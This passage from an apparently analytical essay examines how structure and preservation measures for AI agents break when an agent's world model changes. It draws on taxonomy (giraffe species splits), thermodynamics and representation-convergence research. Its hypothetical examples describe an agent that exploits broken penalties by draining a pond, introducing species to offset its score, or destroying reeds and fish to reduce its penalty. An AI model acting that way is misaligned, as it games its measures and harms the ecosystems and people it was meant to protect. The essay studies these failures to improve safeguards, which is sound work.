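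The false complexity came from cells whose averages were near the border between two buckets. Suppose the border is at 0.33 and the averages along one row are all between 0.32 and 0.34. Tiny random differences then put neighboring cells into different buckets, and the row turns into a random pattern that gzip can't compress well. An agent that used this measure would try to preserve a pattern that came from rounding.

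Aaronson and colleagues changed the method to use seven thresholds instead of three and to let each cell move by one bucket if that made the file smaller. There were far too many combinations of moves to check, so as a shortcut the program changed a cell to the most common value in its row if it was within one bucket of that value. The false peak flattened out. The curve for the original cup, in which particles block one another, still rose and fell, though it was somewhat noisier.

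The shortcut works along rows because the cream starts in a horizontal layer. If it had started on the left side of the cup, the program would have needed to use columns, so the better measure relies on more knowledge of the particular thing it measures. The correction is well supported for the cup without interactions, because there is a proof to compare it with. For the interacting cup, the evidence is only numerical, and Aaronson and colleagues left a proof as an open problem.

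They also raise the charge of arbitrariness against themselves. Somebody has to decide which details are "interesting", and a blur suited to human eyes might reveal more about human vision than about coffee. Their reply is that physics favors some choices over others. Particles interact with whatever is near them in space, so it makes sense to average over nearby positions and not, for example, over similar momenta. In the automaton, a cell can directly affect only its neighbors, so averaging over blocks of adjacent cells follows the causal structure of the system. (Diamonds would follow it more exactly than squares, but they presume the difference is insignificant.)

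The need to respect causal structure seems a good reason not to average over every seventeenth cell. It is less helpful for choosing between g = 5 and g = 15, or between three buckets and seven, since all of these respect the same causal structure. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is based on human intuition and perceptions of complexity, and they would prefer one that was not.

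One candidate measure, called sophistication, determines the smoothing from the string itself instead of leaving the choice to the investigator. It is the length of the shortest program that lists a set of strings in which the given string is a typical member. The set takes the place of the blurred picture. But a coffee cup that evolves from a simple start under a simple random rule almost always has low sophistication, because the set of likely cups at any given moment is easy to specify. Sophistication would therefore miss the swirls of cream, which are the structure that the investigator wanted to measure.

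### The assembly index

The assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to make an object from basic units, where anything already made can be reused without repeating the steps that made it. Making the word BANANA from single letters takes at least four steps: N and A make NA, two copies of NA make NANA, B and A make BA, and BA and NANA make BANANA. Its index is therefore 4. If the basic units are the syllables BA and NA, the index is 2.

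The index belongs to assembly theory, which chemists and astrobiologists developed partly to detect alien life. For molecules, the basic units are chemical bonds, and chemists can estimate the index with a mass spectrometer, which breaks a molecule apart. A molecule with many distinct parts tends to produce many distinct fragments. In the samples tested, only life or technology produced detectable quantities of molecules with an index above about 15. Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, contrast this measurement with standard information theory, which they regard as subjective because an observer has to assign the states.

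But someone also has to choose the building blocks. *Quantifying the Complexity of Materials with Assembly Theory* (Patarroyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) extends the assembly index to crystals by counting steps in two stages. The first stage builds the unit cell, the crystal's smallest repeating block, from bonds, and the second builds the crystal from unit cells. For a piece of the mineral haggite three cells long, wide and high, the stages take 5 and 7 steps, for a total of 12.

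Minerals have also been the subject of a dispute about what the index can show. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (Hazen, Burns and colleagues, 2024) reports the index for clusters of atoms that form in water without living cells and then become part of minerals. Some of the clusters had an index above 15. Two published ways of counting steps also gave different results for the same cluster. The "split-branch" method counts the formation of a bond as a step, while the "exact" method starts with the bonds already formed and looks for the true minimum.

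| Cluster found in | Split-branch index | Exact index |
|---|---|---|
| Calcite | 3 | 2 |
| Vesuvianite | 10 | 8 |
| Fluor-uvite (a tourmaline) | 14 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

Paddlewheelite scores above 15 by one method and below it by the other. Hazen and colleagues add that the threshold of 15 came from split-branch values, so the equivalent threshold for exact values is probably 13 or 14.

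Walker and colleagues replied that the threshold applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, and that it is based on measured rather than calculated values. They wrote that using atoms or quarks as building blocks instead of bonds would change the index, and so presumably the threshold. In *Reply to 'Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life'* (2024), Hazen and colleagues answered that they had used bonds, that these were largely covalent, and that they had used the theory's own published calculator. They accepted that inorganic molecules might have a different maximum, but argued that if the theory worked only for organic molecules, it could not be the sole test for unknown kinds of life.

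Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly Spaces*, define the index relative to an "assembly space", which consists of the possible objects, their basic units and the permitted ways of joining them. They leave open whether a single threshold applies to every kind of material. Hazen and colleagues appear to have shown that 15 is not a universal boundary for calculated indices, but the finding about organic molecules still stands. Walker and colleagues themselves point out that the index changes with the units, which matters more for a preservation measure. They use bonds because spectrometers can test the result, which is a good reason for a chemist but gives a conservation agency no reason to count bonds rather than cells or frogs.

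Assembly theory also combines the index with the number of copies of each object, in a total called assembly:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) · (nᵢ − 1) / N_T

For each kind of object i, aᵢ is the assembly index and nᵢ is the number of copies, while N_T is the total number of objects. Because the weight grows exponentially with aᵢ, small differences in how aᵢ is counted matter. Switching from exact to split-branch values multiplies the ilmajokite cluster's weight by e³, or about 20, but the calcite cluster's by only e, or about 2.7. If A were used as a structure measure, a unique object would contribute nothing, since nᵢ − 1 would be zero. The last copy of a book would therefore have no weight, contrary to Vidal and Delahaye's rule of thumb.

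### Two kinds of argon

It is tempting to think that these choices are only a matter of bookkeeping and that a physical quantity such as entropy must have one true value. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued otherwise, using an old puzzle known as the Gibbs paradox. A partition divides a box into two equal halves, each with the same amount of gas at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix. If the gases are different, each expands into twice its original volume, and the total entropy rises by

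ΔS = nR ln 2

where n is the total number of moles of gas (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules) and R is the gas constant, about 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. For one mole in total, the rise is about 5.76 joules per kelvin. If both halves contain the same gas, the rise is zero. The puzzle is that the formula doesn't depend on how different the gases are. Two gases that are almost indistinguishable still give the full 5.76, and then the figure suddenly drops to zero when they become identical.

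When a partition between two gases at the same temperature and pressure is removed, entropy rises if the gases differ but not if they are the same. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), Jaynes explains this difference by what restoring the original state requires. If the gases differ, every molecule has to go back to the half it came from, which requires some change in the outside world. If they are the same, it doesn't matter which molecule is where, so putting the partition back is enough.

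Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically except that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element called whifnium and A1 does not. An experimenter today could not tell them apart. If one half of the box held pure A1 and the other pure A2, this experimenter would correctly report that removing the partition did not change the entropy. An experimenter who had whifnium would report a rise of 5.76 joules per kelvin for one mole of gas, even if every atom followed the same path in both cases. Jaynes concludes that neither experimenter is wrong, because entropy is a property of the class of microstates to which someone assigns the gas, and the two experimenters assign it to different classes.

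The larger figure determines how much work the experimenter can get from the gas. A piston made of whifnium lets A2 through but blocks A1, so A1 does work by pushing the piston as it expands. With a second imaginary element that lets only A1 through, the experimenter can also get work from A2. The total is T · ΔS, or about 1,730 joules for one mole at 300 kelvin, and the energy comes from heat in the surroundings. To someone who believes there is only one kind of argon, the gas seems unchanged while heat has turned entirely into work, in apparent violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes adds that someone who knew that A2 was itself a mixture of two kinds could fool the better-informed experimenter in the same way, and so on without end.

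Many textbooks instead attribute the paradox to counting swaps of identical particles as new microstates, and they often appeal to quantum mechanics to justify leaving the swaps out. *Is There a Unique Physical Entropy?* (Dieks, 2012) examines the case where swaps are counted. Removing the partition between two halves of the same gas doubles the number of states available to each particle. With N particles in each half, the microscopic entropy then rises by 2Nk ln 2, which is again 5.76 joules per kelvin for one mole in total, while the thermodynamic entropy does not change. Dieks defends counting the swaps for classical particles, arguing that each particle has its own path and that a physical exchange of two particles is a real event. This disagreement over which microstates to count does not affect Jaynes's point about A1 and A2.

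Entropy is still objective once experimenters have chosen which quantities to observe and control. They can check the predicted heat and work with instruments, and a wrong value for the entropy will give wrong predictions. Jaynes's condition is that they keep to the quantities they chose. McGlynn recalls Jaynes's earlier formulation that one physical system corresponds to many thermodynamic systems, each with its own entropy. The other measures also give objective facts about the world once someone has fixed the description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string in a stated language is a definite number even if nobody can compute it. Two people who apply the same squares, buckets and version of gzip to the same coffee cup will get files of the same size.

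## What a new world model does to the score

When an agent adopts a better model of the world, its structure measure may return a different number even if the formula and the world stay the same. If d is the old description and d′ is the new one, the preservation term should compare the baseline score, m(d(s₀)), with the present score, m(d(s)). But after changing models, the agent computes the present score as m(d′(s)). If the designer stored the baseline score as a number, the agent will subtract a score under one description from a score under another.

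The size and direction of the error depend on how the new categories relate to the old ones. The new model may have no counterpart to an old category, merge two categories, split one into several, or sort things by entirely different criteria. In the earlier example, a pond holds four frogs each of kinds A, B and C, and the agent earns 10 for draining it. If the measure is the number of kinds and λ = 5, the penalty stops the agent from draining the pond under the old model.

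### A category disappears

De Blanc describes a temperature-keeping agent whose goal depends on the movement of atoms. A quantum ontology may contain no reference to atoms, which would leave the agent with nothing to put into its formula.

A physicist could repair this by hand, but would have to choose between two definitions of temperature. In a simple classical gas, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms. Quantum statistical physics defines it by how a system's entropy changes with its energy. The two definitions give very nearly the same temperature for the air in a room, but different temperatures for helium near absolute zero, because helium atoms keep a good deal of kinetic energy however cold the helium gets.

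Even when a measure is undefined in a new world model, a program that computes it usually returns something. Suppose the pond-keeping agent moves to a model that contains only molecules, and the code that looks for frogs finds none. If the code reports zero kinds and the stored baseline is 3, the penalty is 15 whatever the agent does. The agent nets −5 by draining the pond and −15 by leaving it alone, so it drains the pond. If the code also recomputes the baseline, it finds zero kinds there too, so the penalty is always zero and the agent drains the pond for a gain of 10. If m instead counts the kinds of whatever is on the list, it now counts kinds of molecule. A living pond and the mud left after draining both contain thousands of these, so the score is far above 3 either way and there is no penalty.

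Draining the pond scores 10 higher than leaving it alone in all of these versions, because the penalty no longer varies with what happens to the frogs. A sensible programmer would make the agent stop and ask for help when a category goes missing. That would catch the code that finds no frogs, but not the code that counts molecules, which shows no sign of an error.

### Two kinds merge

Suppose the new model treats A and B as one kind, perhaps because they turn out to be two color forms that breed freely with each other. The pond then has eight frogs of one kind and four of another, so the number of kinds is 2 and the effective number of kinds, exp(H), is about 1.89. The stored baseline is still 3, so the agent incurs a penalty of 5 for the plain count even though every frog is alive and healthy.

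The agent can remove this penalty by introducing a new species of frog. Ordinarily it would gain nothing by doing so, but the merger has left the score below the baseline, so adding a species would bring it back up. The new frogs could harm those already in the pond, and the agent would be introducing them only to offset a change in its own world model.

Recomputing the baseline under the new model removes the false penalty, because the pond then had two kinds before and still has two. But it also weakens the protection. Draining the pond now destroys two kinds instead of three, so the penalty is only 10, equal to the agent's reward for the job. The agent is therefore indifferent to draining the pond, because the designer chose λ = 5 for a world with three kinds.

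A merger can also hide later losses. If all four frogs formerly classified as A die, the new model still contains two kinds. Whether this matters depends on why people wanted to protect the frogs. If A and B really are one species, the old score was arguably a mistake, and a conservationist might be glad to see it corrected, but somebody who valued the rare color would not.

Giraffes provide a real example. Specialists used to list Rothschild's giraffe and the Nubian giraffe as separate subspecies. According to CMS's *Proposal for a Concerted Action for the Masai Giraffe* (2025), which Ethiopia submitted to the Convention on Migratory Species, genetic analysis found the two identical, and a taxonomic review merged Rothschild's into the Nubian. The population of about 2,100 Rothschild's giraffes was growing and had been listed as Near Threatened, a fairly mild status, while the 650 or so Nubian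 giraffes were Critically Endangered after an estimated 95% decline. The combined subspecies has about 2,750 animals. The merger shortened the list of subspecies by one although no giraffe died, and losing all 650 of the original Nubian giraffes would no longer shorten it.

### One kind splits

TurnTrout describes a case of splitting that involves a tiled floor. The agent's whitelist does not permit breaking up the floor, so at first prying up the tiles counts as a side effect, since it turns the floor into something else. Later the agent comes to see the floor as many separate tiles. It then no longer counts removing them as a side effect, because each one is still a tile after the agent has stacked it in a corner.

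Recomputing the baseline doesn't help here. If the room had 200 tiles, the new model's count is 200 both before and after the agent acts, and no tile has changed class. The agent destroyed the tiles' arrangement, which the new list of objects does not record.

In the pond example, the problem is the baseline. Suppose a study of the frogs' calls shows that A is really two kinds that look alike, A1 and A2, with two frogs of each, and that B likewise splits evenly into B1 and B2. Meanwhile, all four frogs of kind C die. The pond now has eight frogs, two each of four kinds. Every share is 1/4, so H = ln 4 and exp(H) = 4. Both measures have gone up against the stored baseline of 3, so the preservation term is zero. The agent therefore records an improvement, even though a third of the frogs have died and one entire kind is gone.

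To recompute the baseline, the agent applies the new model to the original pond, which had two frogs each of A1, A2, B1 and B2 and four of C. Of these five kinds, the first four each have a share of 1/6 and C has a share of 1/3, so H is about 1.561 and exp(H) is about 4.76.

| Model used for the baseline | Model used for the present | Number of kinds | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
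| Old | New | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 |
| New | New | 5 → 4 | 4.76 → 4 |

The middle row is a mixed-baseline error. A little algebra separates its two causes:

m(d′(s)) − m(d(s₀)) = [m(d′(s)) − m(d′(s₀))] + [m(d′(s₀)) − m(d(s₀))]

The first bracket is the change in score when the world changes under a fixed description, and the second is the change when only the description changes. The number of kinds appears to rise by 1 because the pond lost one kind and the change of description added two to the count.

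The bottom row shows the loss but does not fully match the top row. By the plain count, the loss is 1 under both models. By the effective number of kinds, it is 1 under the old model and only 0.76 under the new one. With λ = 5, the penalty for the same four deaths therefore falls from 5 to about 3.8. It falls because the frogs of kind C are now one kind among five, and the extra weight the measure gives C for being the most common is too small to make up the difference.

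To recompute the score, the agent also needs enough data about the original pond. If it saved only the number 3, or the counts 4, 4 and 4, it cannot tell how many frogs of kind A belonged to A1. Sound recordings of the original pond would be enough to find out. If the new distinction depended on a gene, the agent would need tissue samples taken before anyone knew the gene was important. The frogs of kind C are the hardest to check because they are gone. C may also have been two kinds, in which case the pond went from six kinds to four.

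The choice of baseline can reduce the risk. With the step-by-step baseline that Krakovna and colleagues prefer, the agent can use the same model to describe the present state and the prediction. If the baseline is instead the state when the agent was switched on, the designer has to keep a detailed record of that state for as long as the agent runs.

When *Worrying about the Vase* came out, TurnTrout had already considered a general rule against such errors, that the same world should get the same score before and after a change of ontology. Formally, m′(d′(s)) = m(d(s)) for every state s, where m′ is a revised measure. If m is left unrevised, the pond breaks this rule as soon as A and B split. TurnTrout was optimistic at first, but came to think it would be tricky to prove that a whitelist stays the same across changes of ontology, even given the correct mapping between old and new categories.

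### Species lists

Biologists often split one kind into several, partly because they disagree about what a species is. Conservation law and funding depend on the results. A common textbook definition counts animals as one species if they can interbreed. Under a phylogenetic species concept, a species is roughly the smallest group with a shared ancestry and a distinguishing feature, so local populations often count as separate species.

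*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) reviews published cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms both ways. The surveys that used a phylogenetic concept found 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. The figure may not hold for all organisms, since biologists probably don't choose at random which groups to classify twice. But an increase of that size could keep a preservation term from registering many extinctions. If an agent's stored baseline is 100 species and a new model finds 148 in the same forest, 48 of them, almost a third, could die out before the score fell below the baseline.

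Splitting has the opposite effect on the number of threatened species. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* discusses what some biologists call taxonomic inflation. Each species that results from a split has a smaller population and range than the original, so many more species meet the criteria for the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) catalogue of extinction risk. An agent that scored a forest by its number of species would record a gain from a split, and one that scored it by how few species were threatened would probably record a loss. Agapow and colleagues list an apparent change in the number of endangered species among the consequences, along with political fallout and difficulty deciding what to conserve.

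In August 2025, an IUCN specialist group recognized four species of giraffe where it had recognized one, though the giraffes themselves had not changed. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* explains that biologists had historically treated giraffes as a single species with nine subspecies, and that the group reconsidered this after a decade of new evidence from genes, anatomy and geography. Cheaper sequencing helped produce the genetic evidence. TRT World's *Africa's giraffes aren't all the same* reports that scientists gathered genetic samples from more than 2,000 giraffes over 20 years, while the cost of sequencing a genome fell from tens of thousands of dollars to about $100.

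The population estimates in that report are about 7,000 northern giraffes, 21,000 reticulated, 44,000 Masai and 69,000 southern. For an agent that counts giraffe species, the split raises the score from 1 to 4. The effective number of species rises only to about 3.1, because the four populations differ so much in size. If every northern giraffe then died, an agent using the old model would record a 5% fall in the number of giraffes and no loss of species. If it used the new model but kept the old baseline, it would compare a score of 3 with a baseline of 1, so there would be no penalty either. It would record the loss of one species in four only if it used the new model for both the score and the baseline.

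The IUCN judges extinction risk partly by how fast a population has shrunk. Over three generations, which for giraffes is about 30 years, a fall of 30% can make a species Vulnerable, 50% Endangered and 80% Critically Endangered. The Red List assessments that CMS compiles, all made under the old classification, show how much the answer depends on which animals go into the group:

| Group assessed | Estimated change over about 30 years | Category |
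|---|---|---|
| All giraffes as one species | 36–40% decline | Vulnerable |
| Nubian | 95% decline | Critically Endangered |
| Kordofan | More than 80% decline | Critically Endangered |
| Reticulated | About 56% decline | Endangered |
| Masai | 49–51% decline | Endangered |
| Angolan | Marked increase | Least Concern |

The Nubian and Kordofan giraffes are now subspecies of the northern giraffe, and the Angolan giraffe belongs to the southern species. IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation* argues that healthy southern populations had masked steep declines among the others. Specialists could still see the declines because they had assessed most of the subspecies separately, but the main assessment now takes place at the level of the four species. The IUCN group planned new Red List assessments of these species for 2025 and 2026, and the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's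 *4 giraffe species recognized in historic IUCN decision* says preliminary findings suggest that three of them may qualify as threatened. Some taxonomists still dispute the number of species, so the classification may change again.

American regulators had already worked with the four species in 2024. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Listing the Giraffe* (2024) proposed to list the three northern subspecies as endangered and the reticulated and Masai giraffes as threatened. It found that the southern giraffe did not warrant protection on its own, but proposed to treat it as threatened because it looks so much like the others. This seems sensible, because a law that protects the northern giraffe but not the southern one is of little use if an inspector can't tell which kind a giraffe product came from.

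The petition behind this proposal also allowed for a change in ontology. Five conservation groups asked the agency in 2017 to list the giraffe as one species. Because they knew the classification was disputed, they added an alternative request covering every subspecies or distinct population in case the consensus changed. A designer could likewise write a second version of a preservation term for a second world model. But the petitioners knew which other classifications were likely, while the designer of a learning agent may not know which other models are likely.

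Recomputing a baseline has been hard for giraffes too. The CMS document names four species in its title, but its paragraphs on conservation status still follow the old classification, with a note that they need updating. The Nubian giraffe's decline starts from a 1970s estimate of 9,038 animals in a national park in South Sudan. The Kordofan giraffe's decline starts from a total of 13,704 in five countries, and the figure for South Sudan is again 9,038. The same animals have apparently gone into both baselines, and nobody can now check the original estimate. If they were all Nubian, the Kordofan giraffe has fallen from about 4,700 to 2,000, a decline of 57% rather than more than 80%, which would count as Endangered rather than Critically Endangered by this criterion.

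allAfrica's *Bats, Bushbabies and Aardvark Edge Closer to Extinction in Southern Africa* explains that a species may move to a higher risk category on the Red List because of a real decline or because of new knowledge, such as the discovery that earlier counts were too high. People who use the Red List are used to asking which kind of change they are looking at. An agent that kept the two brackets of the equation above as separate entries could make the same distinction.

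### The new categories cut across the old ones

A model may also sort the same things by a different feature. Suppose the agent's new model groups the frogs by where they feed, because this is better for predicting how many insects the pond will have next summer. Each feeding group contains frogs of all three of the old kinds:

| Feeding group | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
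| Bank | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Reeds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If all the frogs of kind C die, the new model's groups are left with three, three and two members. The number of kinds stays at 3, even though the agent has applied the new model to both states. The effective number falls only from 3 to about 2.95, so the penalty is about 0.24 instead of 5. If the four frogs that feed in open water die instead, an entire kind is lost under the new model, while all three kinds survive under the old one.

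The remedy that worked for splitting fails here because no combination of feeding groups contains exactly the frogs of kind C. The new model is no worse than the old one, since ecologists often have good reason to group animals by what they eat and where.

Switching between sets of categories that cut across one another can even reverse a ranking. The philosopher David Miller showed this in the 1970s in an argument about truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Philosophers who wanted to say that science progresses through a series of false theories needed a way to measure how close each one is to the truth, and a natural suggestion is to count its errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller's objection is the most powerful and influential argument against this whole approach.

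Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster says it is not hot but is rainy and windy, which is one error. Another says it is not hot, not rainy and not windy, which is three errors. Now suppose we call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

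| Forecast | Restated in the new terms | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

The forecast that scored worst now scores best, even though each row describes the same weather in both vocabularies, with no information lost.

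The definitions are symmetrical, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer either set of words. We might call "Minnesotan" an artificial word built out of real ones, but somebody who grew up with the new vocabulary could say the same about "rainy", which means "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

A penalty for changing chosen variables also depends on the agent's world model. Suppose a wetland has frogs, reeds and fish, the model has a yes-or-no variable for whether each is present, and the agent loses 5 points for each variable that changes. It loses 5 points for wiping out the frogs and 15 for wiping out all three. The agent then adopts a model with the variables "frogs present", "frogs and reeds match" and "frogs and fish match", where two things match if both are present or both are absent. All three variables are true of the original wetland. Wiping out only the frogs makes all of them false,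 so the agent loses 15 points. Wiping out everything makes only the first false, because the frogs, reeds and fish are all absent, so the agent loses 5. An agent that had already killed the frogs could reduce its penalty from 15 to 5 by wiping out the reeds and fish.

This model is contrived, but less than it looks. Engineers often save space by storing one value in full and recording only how the others differ from it. The matching variables record these differences.

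One reply to Miller is that only some properties are natural. On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" mark real divisions in the world. The philosopher David Armstrong held that developed science has to find out which properties are genuine. An objection is that until science has done so, nobody can estimate how close a theory is to the truth. Someone who learns only that it is raining would like to conclude that the first forecast in the table is closer to the truth than the second, because the two differ only about rain and the first gets it right. That follows if "rainy" is one of the genuine properties, but if "Minnesotan" is genuine instead, the second forecast may be closer.

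The Encyclopedia answers that there could be evidence about which properties are genuine, such as whether they enter into causal relations. An investigator who was still uncertain could assign probabilities to the candidate sets of properties and use them to compute a weighted average of the distances. In the wetland, a disease can kill the frogs and leave the reeds and fish alone. This is one change in the ordinary vocabulary but three simultaneous changes with a single cause in the matching vocabulary. That looks like a good reason to prefer the ordinary variables, and it depends on how wetlands behave rather than on which words came first.

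Pavel Tichý and Graham Oddie replied differently, denying that the two vocabularies are equivalent. We can picture each possible state of the weather as a corner of a cube, with neighboring corners differing in one respect. In the original vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbors, but their supposed translations into the other vocabulary are at opposite corners of its cube. If a possibility's place among its neighbors is part of what makes it that possibility, at least one of the translations must be wrong, and the two counts of errors don't contradict each other.

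This has a serious drawback. Two groups of meteorologists could respond to the same evidence with corresponding forecasts, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. Physicists can also formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic quantities, and the two versions might not be comparable. The Encyclopedia concludes that a realist who wants to avoid these consequences must say that some conceptual frameworks really are better than others.

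Denying that one model's sentences translate into the other's helps the designer of a preservation term even less. The agent has to act on a single wetland, and the two models lead to different actions whether or not their sentences mean the same thing. The designer needs some version of the first reply, along with a reason to expect that the agent will learn to describe the wetland in terms of frogs, reeds and fish rather than in terms of whether they match.

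## How stable the concepts of learned models are

If every capable model divided the world into the same categories, a better model would still represent frogs, reeds and fish, and the old measure would carry over. But if the categories depend on a network's size, its training data or a setting an engineer chose, almost any upgrade could change the score. Comparisons of trained networks suggest that models mostly agree on broad categories and less on fine distinctions, but nearly all of these comparisons involve models of images and text rather than the world models of agents.

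### How researchers read concepts out of a network

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a long list of unlabeled numbers, called activations. One tool for finding a concept in them is a probe, a simple formula that predicts some property of the input from the activations. To build a frog probe, a researcher records the activations for photos with and without frogs, then fits a weighted sum that is high for the photos with frogs and low for the rest. If the probe also works on new photos, the activations contain information about frogs.

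A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, and finding it doesn't show that the network uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that probes may be able to extract several different descriptions from the same activations. In the board game Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether researchers described each piece by its color or by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

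A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations x as a combination of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, the W and b terms are learned numbers, and σ keeps the entries of f from going negative. Each entry of f, called a latent, gives the strength of one direction. Training minimizes

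‖x − x̂‖² + β · S(f)

where S(f) grows when many latents are active at once and β sets how much that matters. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and gives it a label, such as "frog". Somebody also has to choose the number of latents in the dictionary.

### What a latent state keeps

No tool can recover a concept that the network has discarded. Kim explains in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) that world models differ in what their latent states keep. Some keep enough to reconstruct every pixel, while others, such as the game-playing system MuZero, keep only what bears on reward and the choice of action. Kim argues that the right amount to keep depends on what the state is for, so keeping more does not in itself make a state better.

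An agent rewarded for draining ponds with a digger needs a latent state that represents the depth of the water and the firmness of the soil, but it may not need to represent frogs. If engineers retrain the model to predict video, the latent state may come to represent frogs because they move and change the picture. Kim notes that even a state that predicts observations well can lose distinctions that affect reward. A preservation term is a reward that the model's training may never have included, so good performance at the original task does not ensure that the model represents frogs.

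### The case for convergence and its critics

Two networks with the same training data can represent the same cat with completely different lists of numbers, even lists of different lengths. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) shows that researchers can often map one network's activations onto another's using examples that both have processed. The method worked for images, text and parts of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Comparing the raw numbers therefore exaggerates how much models differ, and most studies instead compare which examples each model represents similarly.

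Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could solve more tasks were more alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, and found that better language models agreed more with the vision models. Their explanation is that each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that must do many things has fewer to choose from. If this is right, concepts should become more stable as agents become more general. (Theorems about "natural latents" guarantee agreement on certain variables, but only under strict conditions.)

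To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues took each picture and found the ten pictures that the vision model placed closest to it and the ten captions that the language model placed closest to its caption. If three of the ten matched, that picture scored 0.3. The overall score was the average of the pictures' scores. With 1,024 pictures, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Several later papers dispute what such scores mean. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size alone can raise them. Wider layers raise some similarity scores even between unrelated representations, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match (144 pairs for two 12-layer networks, 2,304 for two 48-layer networks). To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled how inputs were paired between the networks and measured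 how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, the trend toward similar overall arrangements largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which examples were close neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were.

This correction may go too far. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a maximum over many layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

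*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result for the original evidence, from a larger test that kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures but searched for neighbors among up to 15 million examples. The share of the ten nearest neighbors that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but the two models' neighbors almost never matched. With many more candidates, the vision model could match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matched it with a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

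Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of examples instead, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 neighbors. Models that agree at this scale may share little more than broad categories, such as grouping cars with other cars. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

Pairs of models with the same kind of input agreed much more closely. In the larger tests, two vision models or two language models shared 35% to 62% of their nearest neighbors. For a pond-keeping agent, this suggests that replacing one camera-based model with another is less risky than switching from cameras to written reports, though the new camera-based model could still draw many fine distinctions differently.

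Some similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding (2026)* compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. On a common similarity scale from 0 to 1, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612. An untrained network has learned no concepts, so a high score can reflect a shared architecture rather than shared concepts. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure (2026)* nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it says nobody agrees on what the models are converging to. "Overwhelming" seems fair for broad categories but too strong for the details.

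### One dictionary for four language models

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, tested whether language models agree on individual concepts. They trained a single sparse autoencoder dictionary for four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. On average, the shared dictionary accounted for 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as four separate dictionaries did.

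Training pushes the models to use the shared latents in the same way, so some of the agreement is built in. A better test is to freeze the dictionary and attach a model that wasn't used to train it. When Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn and attached it later, the frozen dictionary did about 98% as well as one made for that model alone. They also attached a version of one of the four that had been further trained to follow instructions, and found no loss in performance. This is encouraging for an agent that undergoes modest retraining, but the result comes from one small model whose original version was used to train the dictionary.

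The researchers also labeled 90 latents separately in each model. For 88 of them, all four models' labels described the same concept. However, they had chosen most of the candidates partly because the models used them consistently. In a broader sample of 100 latents, a single shared label met their standard for clarity only about 11% of the time, roughly the same rate as for the best of the separate dictionaries.

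Agreement was much weaker when the researchers tested how the latents affect a model's output. They turned up a latent in each model to four times its usual strong level and recorded the 30 words or word fragments that it promoted most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for matched latents and 0.00 for mismatched ones. The true agreement is probably higher, because this measure misses different words with similar meanings. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in one model and Chinese words with similar meanings in another. Still, latents with the same label can have different effects in different models. A designer who wants an agent to avoid plans that kill frogs needs a "frog" latent that responds to frogs in the futures the agent imagines, as well as to frogs in view.

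### Larger dictionaries contain different concepts

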